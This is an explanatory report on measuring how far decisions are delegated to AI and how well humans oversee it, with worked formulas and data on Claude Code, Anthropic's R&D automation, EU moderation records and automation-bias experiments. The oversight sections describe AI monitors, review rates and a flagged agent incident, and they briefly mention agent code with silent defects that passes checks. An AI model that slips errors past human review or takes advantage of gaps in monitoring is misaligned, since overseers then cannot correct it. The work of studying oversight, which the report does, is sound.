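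Counting seats assumes that human members exercise their own judgement. If two of the five people on the panel always follow the system's recommendation, the panel has at most three human votes. Counting seats also assumes, as adoption figures do, that any power an AI member has is power that people have lost. But an AI member might apply the council's policy more faithfully than a human would. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses the same branch of mathematics to design AI systems that act on people's preferences. It treats a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome, and sets out criteria for judging the rule. A count of coalitions can't distinguish a system designed this way from one that ignores everyone's preferences.

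The model also fits panels, boards and parliaments, which have members and rules, better than it fits wages and popular taste, which come from millions of separate choices rather than a vote. It is hard to say, for example, who belongs to the coalition that decides what people read. Moon and Boudreaux say that their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes, but about half of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about takes place in markets and culture.

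Even so, the study fills a gap in how developers and governments test AI. Their evaluations assess a model's capabilities, safety and alignment, but not its effect on who makes decisions. Boudreaux said in June that RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess that effect for each new model. The audits will have to examine particular deployments, because two cities can install the same model and give it different powers.

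### Tests for a new indicator

A useful indicator has to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that replaces them. One way is to ask whether the result would have been different if the person had wanted something different. A caseworker who has Claude translate her letter can get a different result by changing the letter and having it translated again, but what she wants has no effect on a claim the system settles overnight. The share of organisations using AI doesn't capture this difference, and neither does the automation share, which counts the translation as automation.

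An indicator also has to name the decision and the domain. Two people can count "the share of housing claims refused before a person has read the file" and will get the same answer. But "the share of decisions made by AI" has no sensible total to divide by, since an email filter makes thousands of decisions a day. Naming the domain helps prevent readers from applying a good result in one domain to another. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who could take the wheel. That oversight fails in the same car when the passengers are children.

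Finally, the indicator must be able to show improvement. A running total of jobs that AI has taken over can only rise, so it would look alarming even in a city where people were gaining influence. The time between a claimant's complaint and a corrected payment can rise or fall. If AI helps claimants explain what went wrong and helps staff find the file, that time should fall, which would be evidence against the disempowerment thesis. The comparison needs a baseline from before the change, including how slow and error-prone the forty caseworkers were. An office should measure this before it buys an AI system, because by the fifth year there may be nobody left who remembers how well the old process worked.

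## How to measure what is delegated to AI

In the benefits office's second year, the AI system settled 6,000 of 10,000 claims, so the office delegated 60% of its decisions. That count treats all claims as equally important, and assumes that either AI or a person made each decision alone. A more general delegation share drops both assumptions:

D = Σ(wᵢ × aᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

Here, aᵢ is AI's part in decision i, from 0 if a person decided alone to 1 if AI did. The weight wᵢ reflects how much is at stake. Σ adds up all decisions. If every weight is 1 and every aᵢ is either 0 or 1, D is the plain count.

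Weights matter because organisations tend to hand over small decisions first. Suppose a city's housing department makes 1,000 decisions a month. Of these, 900 are minor, such as whether to send a tenant a reminder. They have a weight of 1, and AI makes 90% of them. The other 100 are major, such as whether to start an eviction. They have a weight of 20, and AI makes 10% of them.

Unweighted: (810 + 10) ÷ 1,000 = 82%

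Weighted: (810 × 1 + 10 × 20) ÷ (900 × 1 + 100 × 20) = 1,010 ÷ 2,900 = 35%

The department then lets AI make 30% of the major decisions, so AI decides whether to evict in 20 more cases a month. The weighted share rises to 49%, but the unweighted share rises only to 84%, which looks like ordinary monthly variation.

The unweighted share can even fall while the weighted share rises. If AI's share of the minor decisions had dropped to 85% in the same month, the unweighted share would have fallen to about 80%, but the weighted share would still have risen, to 47%.

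The obvious objection is that somebody made up the 20. The table repeats the original calculation with other weights.

| Weight of a major decision | AI makes 10% of major decisions | AI makes 30% of major decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 84% |
| 5 | 61% | 69% |
| 20 | 35% | 49% |
| 100 | 17% | 35% |

AI's share of decisions depends so much on the weight given to major ones that "AI makes 35% of our decisions" means very little unless the weight is stated. The direction of change is more reliable, since the share rises in every row, but it can also depend on the weight. In the month when AI made 45 fewer minor decisions and 20 more major ones, the share rises only if a major decision counts for more than 2.25 minor ones. The department should therefore publish the separate figures of 90% and 10% next to any weighted total, so that readers can apply their own weights.

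Money is the easiest weight to collect, but it favours people who have a lot of it. A bank that weighted its lending decisions by amount would count one $500,000 business loan as much as a thousand $500 loans to households, some of which may need the money for heating. The bank could instead ask customers and staff to rank types of decision by how much harm a mistake would do. If the dashboard measures reversibility separately, the ranking should leave out how hard a mistake is to undo, because otherwise one change would move two indicators. The bank should also fix the weights in advance and keep them for several years, because a manager who could revise them every quarter might give less weight to whatever the bank had just automated.

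### What counts as one decision

A housing claim involves five decisions: whether the application is complete, whether the stated income is right, whether the family qualifies, how much it should receive and what the letter should say. When a caseworker decides only whether the family qualifies and AI decides the rest, AI's share is 80% if the office counts all five decisions and zero if it counts only who decided eligibility.

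One solution is to give each claim a total weight of 1 and divide it among the steps. If eligibility gets 0.6 and the other four steps, which AI does, get 0.1 each, AI's part in the claim is 0.4. Splitting a step in two then doesn't change the result, as long as the two halves share the original weight.

Counting steps becomes unworkable with agents, because every small action may be logged as a decision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. If its staff had made ten million decisions that month, AI's share would have been 99.0%. If they had then stopped making five million of those decisions, the share would have risen only to 99.5%, a change that would hardly show on a chart.

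It is better to count a decision once, when it changes something for a person outside the system. For the benefits office, that means counting each payment or refusal, however many files the system opened to reach it.

This rule leaves out the decisions that govern all the others. When the council votes to raise the income limit, that one decision affects thousands of claims. If AI began to draft the limit and the council passed whatever it drafted, the delegation share for claims would stay the same. These decisions are few enough that a percentage is unnecessary. The council could publish a list of its last ten rule changes, with who proposed each one, who wrote it and what the councillors altered.

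### Advice that people nearly always follow

Officially, the office delegated nothing in its first year. But suppose the caseworkers who signed the letters followed the system's recommendation in 98% of claims. That could mean the system was making the decisions, or that most claims are easy and any two competent judges would agree on nearly all of them.

The office could separate these explanations by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of claims until the caseworker has decided. Suppose caseworkers reach the system's answer in 85% of these claims, compared with 98% when they see it first. They would have disagreed with the system in 15 claims out of 100, and the recommendation changed their minds in 13 of them:

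AI's part = (agreement with advice − agreement without advice) ÷ (100% − agreement without advice) = (98 − 85) ÷ (100 − 85) ≈ 87%

Psychologists use a similar ratio, the weight of advice, in experiments to measure how far people move from their first estimate towards an adviser's. The office could use 0.87 as the value of aᵢ in the delegation share for every claim with a visible recommendation. On that basis, it had delegated most of its judgement in the first year, before the system settled any claims on its own.

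The test takes few resources. With 400 hidden claims, chance could move the 85% by about 3.5 points either way, which would put AI's share between 83% and 89%. That is precise enough to rule out the official figure of 0%.

A high value isn't necessarily bad. If the system is right in most of the disputed claims, caseworkers should defer to it, and the families are better off when they do. Finding out whether caseworkers would catch the system's mistakes requires a different test.

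AI advice that people always follow should count as delegation if they would have decided differently without it. A survey can't establish this, because caseworkers who always follow the advice would probably report, sincerely, that they made every decision themselves.

### Planning and execution in Claude Code

Anthropic has come closer than most to counting individual decisions. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to analyse about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, in which a person and Claude took turns. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

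The classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, and Claude made the rest. This split is much more informative than an automation share or a token share because it separates choosing a goal from doing the work to reach it. A caseworker who tells Claude Code to build a spreadsheet of overdue claims, and specifies what "overdue" means, has still made the decisions she is likely to care about.

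A single delegation share would hide the difference between planning and execution. In a session with five planning decisions and twenty execution decisions, Claude would on average make 1.5 of the planning decisions and 16 of the execution decisions, or 70% of the total. If each planning decision counts ten times as much as an execution decision, Claude's share drops to 44%. Neither figure is as useful as separate shares for planning (30%) and execution (80%).

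Anthropic also counted the actions Claude took between instructions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. When users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. Claude therefore tends to work longer unsupervised when users leave the planning to it, but the difference is small enough that counting actions would be a weak substitute for measuring who planned.

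The study also found that the AI did more per prompt for users who, according to the classifier, seemed to know more about the task. This suggests that people don't delegate only because they can't do the work. A prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. With the kind of work and its estimated value held constant, 15% of novice sessions ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, for example through passing tests, compared with 28–33% of sessions with users at the intermediate level or above.

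An expert who hands over twelve actions and gets the intended result arguably has more influence than a novice who hands over five and gives up. This is evidence against treating a rising delegation share as a loss of influence in itself. It isn't strong evidence that expertise causes success, because expertise and success were both rated from the same transcripts. The expertise rating depended partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so a competent person may look like a beginner in a session that is going badly.

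Anthropic's averages cover the full seven months, so they don't show whether people were handing over more of the planning by April. Even monthly figures would need adjusting for changes in the mix of work, because the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%.

The study also excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People probably delegate most in those sessions. If there were as many of them as interactive sessions, and people made only 20% of the planning decisions in them, the human share of planning would fall from 70% to 45%.

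The classifier can attribute only decisions that leave a trace in the transcript. It gives a user no credit for a week spent deciding what to build before opening Claude Code. It can also miss defaults that Claude chooses without mentioning that there was a choice, such as how long to keep customers' data. Anthropic found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions and that their results moved in the expected direction with automatic records, such as whether any code had changed. But it acknowledges that some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

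Anthropic already has most of what it needs for a version weighted by value. It estimates what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and found that the average value rose by 27% over the seven months. It calls these prices coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks, which is all a weight requires. Suppose Claude makes half of the planning decisions in a $50 session and a tenth in a $950 session. Its average share is 30%, or 12% when weighted by value. If Anthropic published both averages every few months, readers could see whether people were keeping control of the expensive work or handing it over too.

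### Who leads AI research at Anthropic

Delegating AI research to AI could matter a great deal because it affects how well people understand and control the next generation of systems. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic published a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs.

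The index uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, AL0 to AL5. According to Mint, 26% of Anthropic's work was at AL4, the "leads" level, in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| Level | Division of work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI works without any person involved | 0% |
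| AL4 | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does less, or nothing at AL0 | Under 10% |

Calculating a delegation share from the table requires deciding how much of a task is delegated at AL3 and AL4. Dividing the level by five gives 0.6 and 0.8. With those values, and zero for the lowest levels, Anthropic has delegated about 59% of its research and development. But a person directs AL3 work closely, so 0.3 is also defensible for AL3, which lowers the share to 40%. If only work that Claude leads counts as delegated, the share is 26%, the figure that made the headlines. Because the share depends so much on these choices, the whole table is much more useful than any one number.

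Levels exaggerate some changes, so a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how much more was delegated. Suppose Claude could nearly complete 25 tasks, but a researcher had to step in once during each. If a better model removes that need, all 25 tasks move from AL3 to AL4 together, though the researchers have given up only one intervention per task. Conversely, Claude could take over much more of the work within AL3 without changing the headline figure.

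Claude's share can also rise because of new work. If people lead 100 tasks and Claude starts leading 35 that nobody would have had time for, Claude leads 26% of the total while people lead as much as before. Anthropic could show how much of the rise came from new work by repeating the calculation for a fixed list of tasks. Epoch AI has drafted a list that might work, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. It used its own judgement to rate each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, and it calls the list a first attempt.

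Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. These records overrepresent work that gets written down. An agent may post an update after every experiment, while a researcher may abandon a bad idea without mentioning it. Claude may also take a confident progress report from another Claude model at face value. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods across companies. People could rate a few hundred of the tasks they supervised, without seeing the model's ratings. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show the size and direction of the error.

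METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a partial outside view, based on internal data and staff interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In the formula, this means aᵢ was still well below 1 for the decisions with the largest weights.

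That is consistent with Claude leading a quarter of the work, but it doesn't confirm the 26%, because a company could double its speed by buying more chips, without delegating more to AI. Readers also can't check the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said the redactions were meant to avoid showing other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep methods secret, but it seems harder to apply to the proportion of tasks at each level, which Anthropic has already published.

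### The share of code that AI writes

Companies more often report how much of their code AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026.

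These shares measure text. Suppose an engineer writes 200 lines of code a week and Claude writes 800, so Claude's share is 80%. A year later, the engineer still writes 200 lines a week but Claude writes 3,800, so its share is 95%. She may still make the same decisions about what the software should do, or she may have stopped reading most of what Claude writes, but the share would be 95% either way.

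The difference between the 80% of code and the 26% of research that Claude leads is roughly what we would expect if people delegated execution before planning. The 80% figure for code inside Anthropic matches the 80% of execution decisions in the Claude Code study only by coincidence, because that study covers decisions by people who use Anthropic's product.

Code shares do help to locate the human part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at the company, an instance of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before. Code reviewers then have considerable influence, because everything waits for them. But a company in a hurry will want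 to automate their work next, so the dashboard should report the delegation of code review separately.

### Content moderation in the European Union

The developers' measurements are voluntary and mostly concern programming. The European Union requires reporting on content moderation, which affects the general public. Under its Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account must usually give the user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023.

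Each statement describes one decision in a fixed set of fields. The platform enters the restriction it imposed, whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms, the type of content, and whether the case began with a complaint or with the platform's own checks. In two other fields, the platform records whether it detected the content by automated means and whether the decision itself was fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

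Recording detection separately from decision is useful because software that finds a suspicious video may either pass it to a moderator or delete it. In the first case, the software chooses what the moderator reviews, but she still decides what happens to the video. Few other public records make this distinction for every decision.

The three answers give a range for the delegation share. Suppose a platform files 100,000 statements, of which 60,000 are fully automated, 25,000 partially automated and 15,000 not automated. The share is between 60%, if people made the decision in all the partial cases, and 85%, if they made it in none. A researcher could assign 0.5 to the partial cases and get 72.5%, but the range is better because nobody outside the platform knows what "partially" involved.

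The restriction field shows how serious a decision is for the person affected. Closing the account of a small business that sells through a platform can end its income, while hiding a rude comment usually does its writer little harm. The Commission could therefore publish the automated share separately for account suspensions and for restrictions on single posts. It should also report each platform separately. If a shopping site files nine million statements about product listings and a social network files one million about posts, the combined share will mostly reflect product listings.

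Platforms fill in the database's fields themselves, and their answers can be implausible. In the database's first months, X reported no automated decisions, although its own transparency report described automated moderation. An analyst who took the statements at face value would have ranked X among the platforms with the most human control. Comparing the database with each platform's transparency reports catches contradictions this large, but it probably misses a platform that calls a decision "partially automated" because a moderator once approved the rule behind it.

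The database also covers only decisions to restrict. When software examines a post and leaves it up, the platform files no statement, even if the post was a threat and the victim had complained. Platforms also don't have to explain removals of bulk deceptive commercial content, such as spam, and they probably automate these removals most. A delegation share calculated from the database therefore describes only the restrictions that a platform has to explain, which are a small part of what its software decides.

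Finally, "automated" is broader than AI. It covers both a filter that blocks a list of forbidden words and a language model that judges whether a joke is hateful, so a platform that replaced the first with the second would file the same answer in both years. This is an advantage for some purposes, because it often matters to users that no person looked, whatever the software was. But a dashboard that tracked only AI would need another answer option on the form to separate fixed rules from systems that learned their behaviour from data.

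### Asking businesses about delegation

Most decisions leave no public record, so a statistical office would have to ask about them. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks, the US Census Bureau currently asks whether a business used AI in any of its business functions during the previous two weeks. Like other adoption questions, this one doesn't distinguish using AI to help with a task from delegating a decision to it.

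The single delegation question suggested for Stanford HAI's company survey would improve on this, but it asks about all of an organisation's decisions together, and few managers could count those. A statistical office could instead ask about a specific decision. It could do this in a short follow-up, perhaps once a year, for businesses that answered yes to the existing question.

| Question | Answers |
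|---|---|
| Which of these did your business decide most often in the last two weeks? | Credit or loans; insurance claims; job applications; tenancy applications; refunds; none of these |
| About how many such decisions did it make? | A number |
| Of every 100, how many took effect without a person approving that case? | None; 1–9; 10–49; 50–89; 90–100; don't know |
| What settled those cases? | Fixed rules in software; AI; both; don't know |
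| Where a person approved an AI recommendation, how often did they choose something else? | Never; less than 1 time in 20; more often; don't know |

The number of decisions each firm makes is essential because large firms make most of them. Suppose 99 small insurers settle 100 claims each by hand, and one large insurer settles 90,100 claims, 95% of them by AI. The average insurer has delegated about 1% of its claims, but AI settles 86% of claims across the industry, so most people who make a claim have it settled by AI.

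The question about fixed rules helps distinguish AI that takes over people's decisions from AI that replaces an older automated system. Banks used scoring formulas to approve loans long before language models existed. If a bank replaces its formula with AI, the AI delegation share might rise from 0% to 90% in a year without any loan officer losing a decision. That change could still matter, for instance if nobody can explain why the new system refuses a loan.

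Answers about approval will understate delegation, for the same reason a caseworker's signature does. The last question in the table helps a little, because it identifies businesses where staff never depart from the AI's recommendation. Researchers could then offer some of these businesses the test in which recommendations are hidden.

If 2,000 businesses that use AI reply, sampling error would shift an estimated percentage of businesses by only about two percentage points. Misunderstood questions could shift it much more, so the office should first sit with a few dozen managers while they answer and ask what they thought each question meant. It could also compare the answers of a hundred willing businesses with their records.

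Once the questions work, the office should keep their wording the same. The Census Bureau's AI question used to ask only about producing goods and services. The Bureau then broadened the wording, which made it harder to compare adoption before and after the change. If an office has to revise a question, it can give the old version to a random half of the sample for a few rounds and measure how much the answers differ.

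Many managers will choose "don't know", especially if their software supplier doesn't explain how the product works. The office should publish the percentage who do so too, because a letting agent who can't tell whether a person or a program turned down last week's applicants has little control over the choice of tenants, however much of the work is actually delegated.

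## How to measure whether people really oversee AI

A delegation share shows how many decisions AI makes, but not how many of its mistakes people stop. That depends on three quantities. Coverage, or the oversight share, is the share of AI decisions that a person reviews or is in a position to stop. Detection is the share of errors in those decisions that the person notices. Correction is the share of noticed errors that lead to a changed result. Multiplying them gives the effective oversight rate, which is the share of all AI errors that people both notice and correct:

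effective oversight rate = coverage × detection × correction

Suppose a person is in a position to stop 73% of an AI agent's actions, notices 40% of the errors among them, and gets 90% of those put right:

73% × 40% × 90% = 26%

The 73% comes from Anthropic's records of how people use agents. The 40% and the 90% are assumptions. With these values, about three in four errors get past people, even though a person is in the loop for most of the agent's actions. Raising coverage to 100% would increase the share of errors stopped only to 36%, while doubling detection to 80% would increase it to 53%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a proposed framework for research on human oversight, similarly ties effectiveness to whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work.

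The multiplication is valid only if errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed decisions. In the benefits office's second year, staff checked 600 of the 6,000 claims the AI system settled each month. If they picked claims at random, they saw about 10% of its errors. If the system sent them the claims with its lowest confidence scores, those 600 might have contained half of the errors, in which case the office should use 50% as its coverage. The office could find out by having somebody independent recheck a few hundred reviewed claims and a few hundred unreviewed ones.

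How well a system picks cases for review can matter more than how accurate it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

### Human involvement in agents' work

The most detailed public figures on coverage come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It used two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One was a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API, each a single use of a tool by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. The other came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions.

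On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. About 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model made these judgements from the context of each call. When Anthropic checked some by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that a call had no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, for example when the agent is moderating a user's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But it can't see whether a customer's staff check the agent's work later, so some calls may have had more oversight than Anthropic could detect.

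People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If calls on simple and complex tasks were equally frequent, and errors were three times as common in the complex ones, people would oversee 77% of calls but be in a position to catch only 72% of errors. The formula's assumption would then slightly overstate oversight.

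Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect people changing the default setting, which requires approval for every action. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

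Users interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add context or a correction by interrupting in about 3% of turns. Claude also stops itself to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses give people a chance to exercise control, but only over problems Claude has recognised.

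Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Anthropic compared these times with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and concluded that people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

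The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion, because METR's figure measures how long a person would need and Anthropic's measures how long Claude ran. An agent that finished a five-hour human task in 42 minutes would produce the same two numbers even if it were using all the autonomy it could handle. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable. Its internal data is somewhat better evidence. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

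The study covers one developer, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, where people can run a program to see whether it works. Long jobs with many tool calls also count for more in the sample than short ones. However, evidence from outside Anthropic is consistent with the study's findings on coverage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

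Coverage can differ greatly depending on whether it counts review by safety staff or by the agent's user. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, examined how AI developers supervise the agents they use internally. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, dedicated reviewers read at most about one transcript in a million. An employee may still have watched the agent work in many of the others. Any report of coverage should therefore specify who is reviewing and what they are looking for.

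### Is being able to intervene enough?

Anthropic argues that people can oversee AI effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It advises governments against requiring approval of each step, which it thinks would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that people sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Anthropic's Plan Mode instead has the user review and edit the whole plan before Claude begins.

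Critics accept that people may approve an agent's requests without really reviewing them, but worry that people who are able to intervene may not really be overseeing the agent either. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of agents' requests, but finds that the pattern is more complicated than nobody reviewing anything. Somebody who trusts an agent after fifty good sessions may be watching it closely or doing something else. If Anthropic is right, people who can intervene should generally notice when they need to.

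*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an error that made the supplied checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read, edit and run the code, and were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

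In one task, for example, the code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| What participants did | Tasks |
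|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked it beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. If they noticed those two as well, detection was 45%, correction was 88% and coverage was 100%. These are close to the values assumed in the worked example, but they depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The share that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another.

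Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Typing activity wasn't much better as a warning. Participants who fixed a defect typed for a smaller share of the time than those who didn't, probably because they were reading and thinking. In a developer's records, someone reading carefully could look the same as someone who is away from the computer.

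The results are more favourable to Anthropic's view when an error is visible. Participants readily identified the errors that made the checks fail. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. But alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though just six people had their tasks in that order.

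Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This weakens the inference from Anthropic's data that experienced users supervise well, because someone can run 750 sessions without learning to read the code.

### Evidence from medicine, law and the military

Doctors make similar mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI suggestion beside each one. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy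 still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Other experiments report far smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and a wrong judgement for correct advice 29 times. The 7% rate stayed about the same under time pressure, which seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the US Military Academy and the general public on an identification task. People switched to incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

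The 7% figure from pathology differs from the radiologists' results partly because the researchers counted differently. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong, while the mammogram figures cover only cases where the AI's advice was wrong. The second kind of count is the relevant one for measuring whether people detect AI errors.

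The pathology and military experiments both had people make a judgement before seeing the advice, then compared it with their answers afterwards. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that making people decide first reduces over-reliance, so an office that shows its caseworkers the AI's recommendation at the top of the file should probably expect worse results than these experiments found.

*Trusting the Tool* also separates two kinds of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. The military experiment measured only errors of commission. Errors of omission may matter more in the benefits office, where staff check the claims that the system marks as doubtful and could easily stop looking for problems in the rest.

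The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An office makes correction harder than it needs to be if staff can approve the AI's answer on a housing claim with one click but have to fill in a two-page form to change it.

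Delay can also make a correction less useful. Pistillo and colleagues propose timing three stages: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run. This would count as a success if only detection were measured. A large incident could also overwhelm reviewers. At Anthropic's review rate of about 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although the company could presumably assign more people in an emergency.

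In 2019, Green and Chen tested algorithmic advice in a setting closer to government. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that participants read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because people anchored on it.

These experiments use artificial tasks, and participants may care less about an exercise than about a patient or a claimant. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that researchers still know little about how people oversee AI in real settings. Court records show that professionals with much at stake can miss errors too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appellate case in which a filing cited court decisions that did not exist. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught the error, and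 the trial court relied on the citations in an order that the appeal court later threw out.

Overall, the evidence supports the critics' view of errors without visible symptoms and Anthropic's view of errors with visible symptoms. It also supports Anthropic's advice against mandatory approval of every step, because an approval reveals little about whether anyone noticed anything. But people who can intervene are not necessarily overseeing effectively, so an organisation has to test whether they are.

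### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded-error test directly measures how well reviewers detect errors. The tester mixes known errors into a reviewer's cases without identifying them, then counts how many the reviewer catches. In the benefits office, a tester could write 50 fictional claims that the AI system appears to have decided wrongly and put them in the reviewers' normal queue. If the reviewers catch 20, the detection rate is 40%.

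If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, the 95% interval around that 40% catch rate runs from about 28% to 54%. In the earlier worked example, that range would put the effective oversight rate between 18% and 35%. Catching 80 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 33% to 47%. Even the smaller test could rule out a manager's claim that staff catch nearly everything. The errors should also be spread over many reviewers, because a test of one caseworker would mostly reflect that person's performance.

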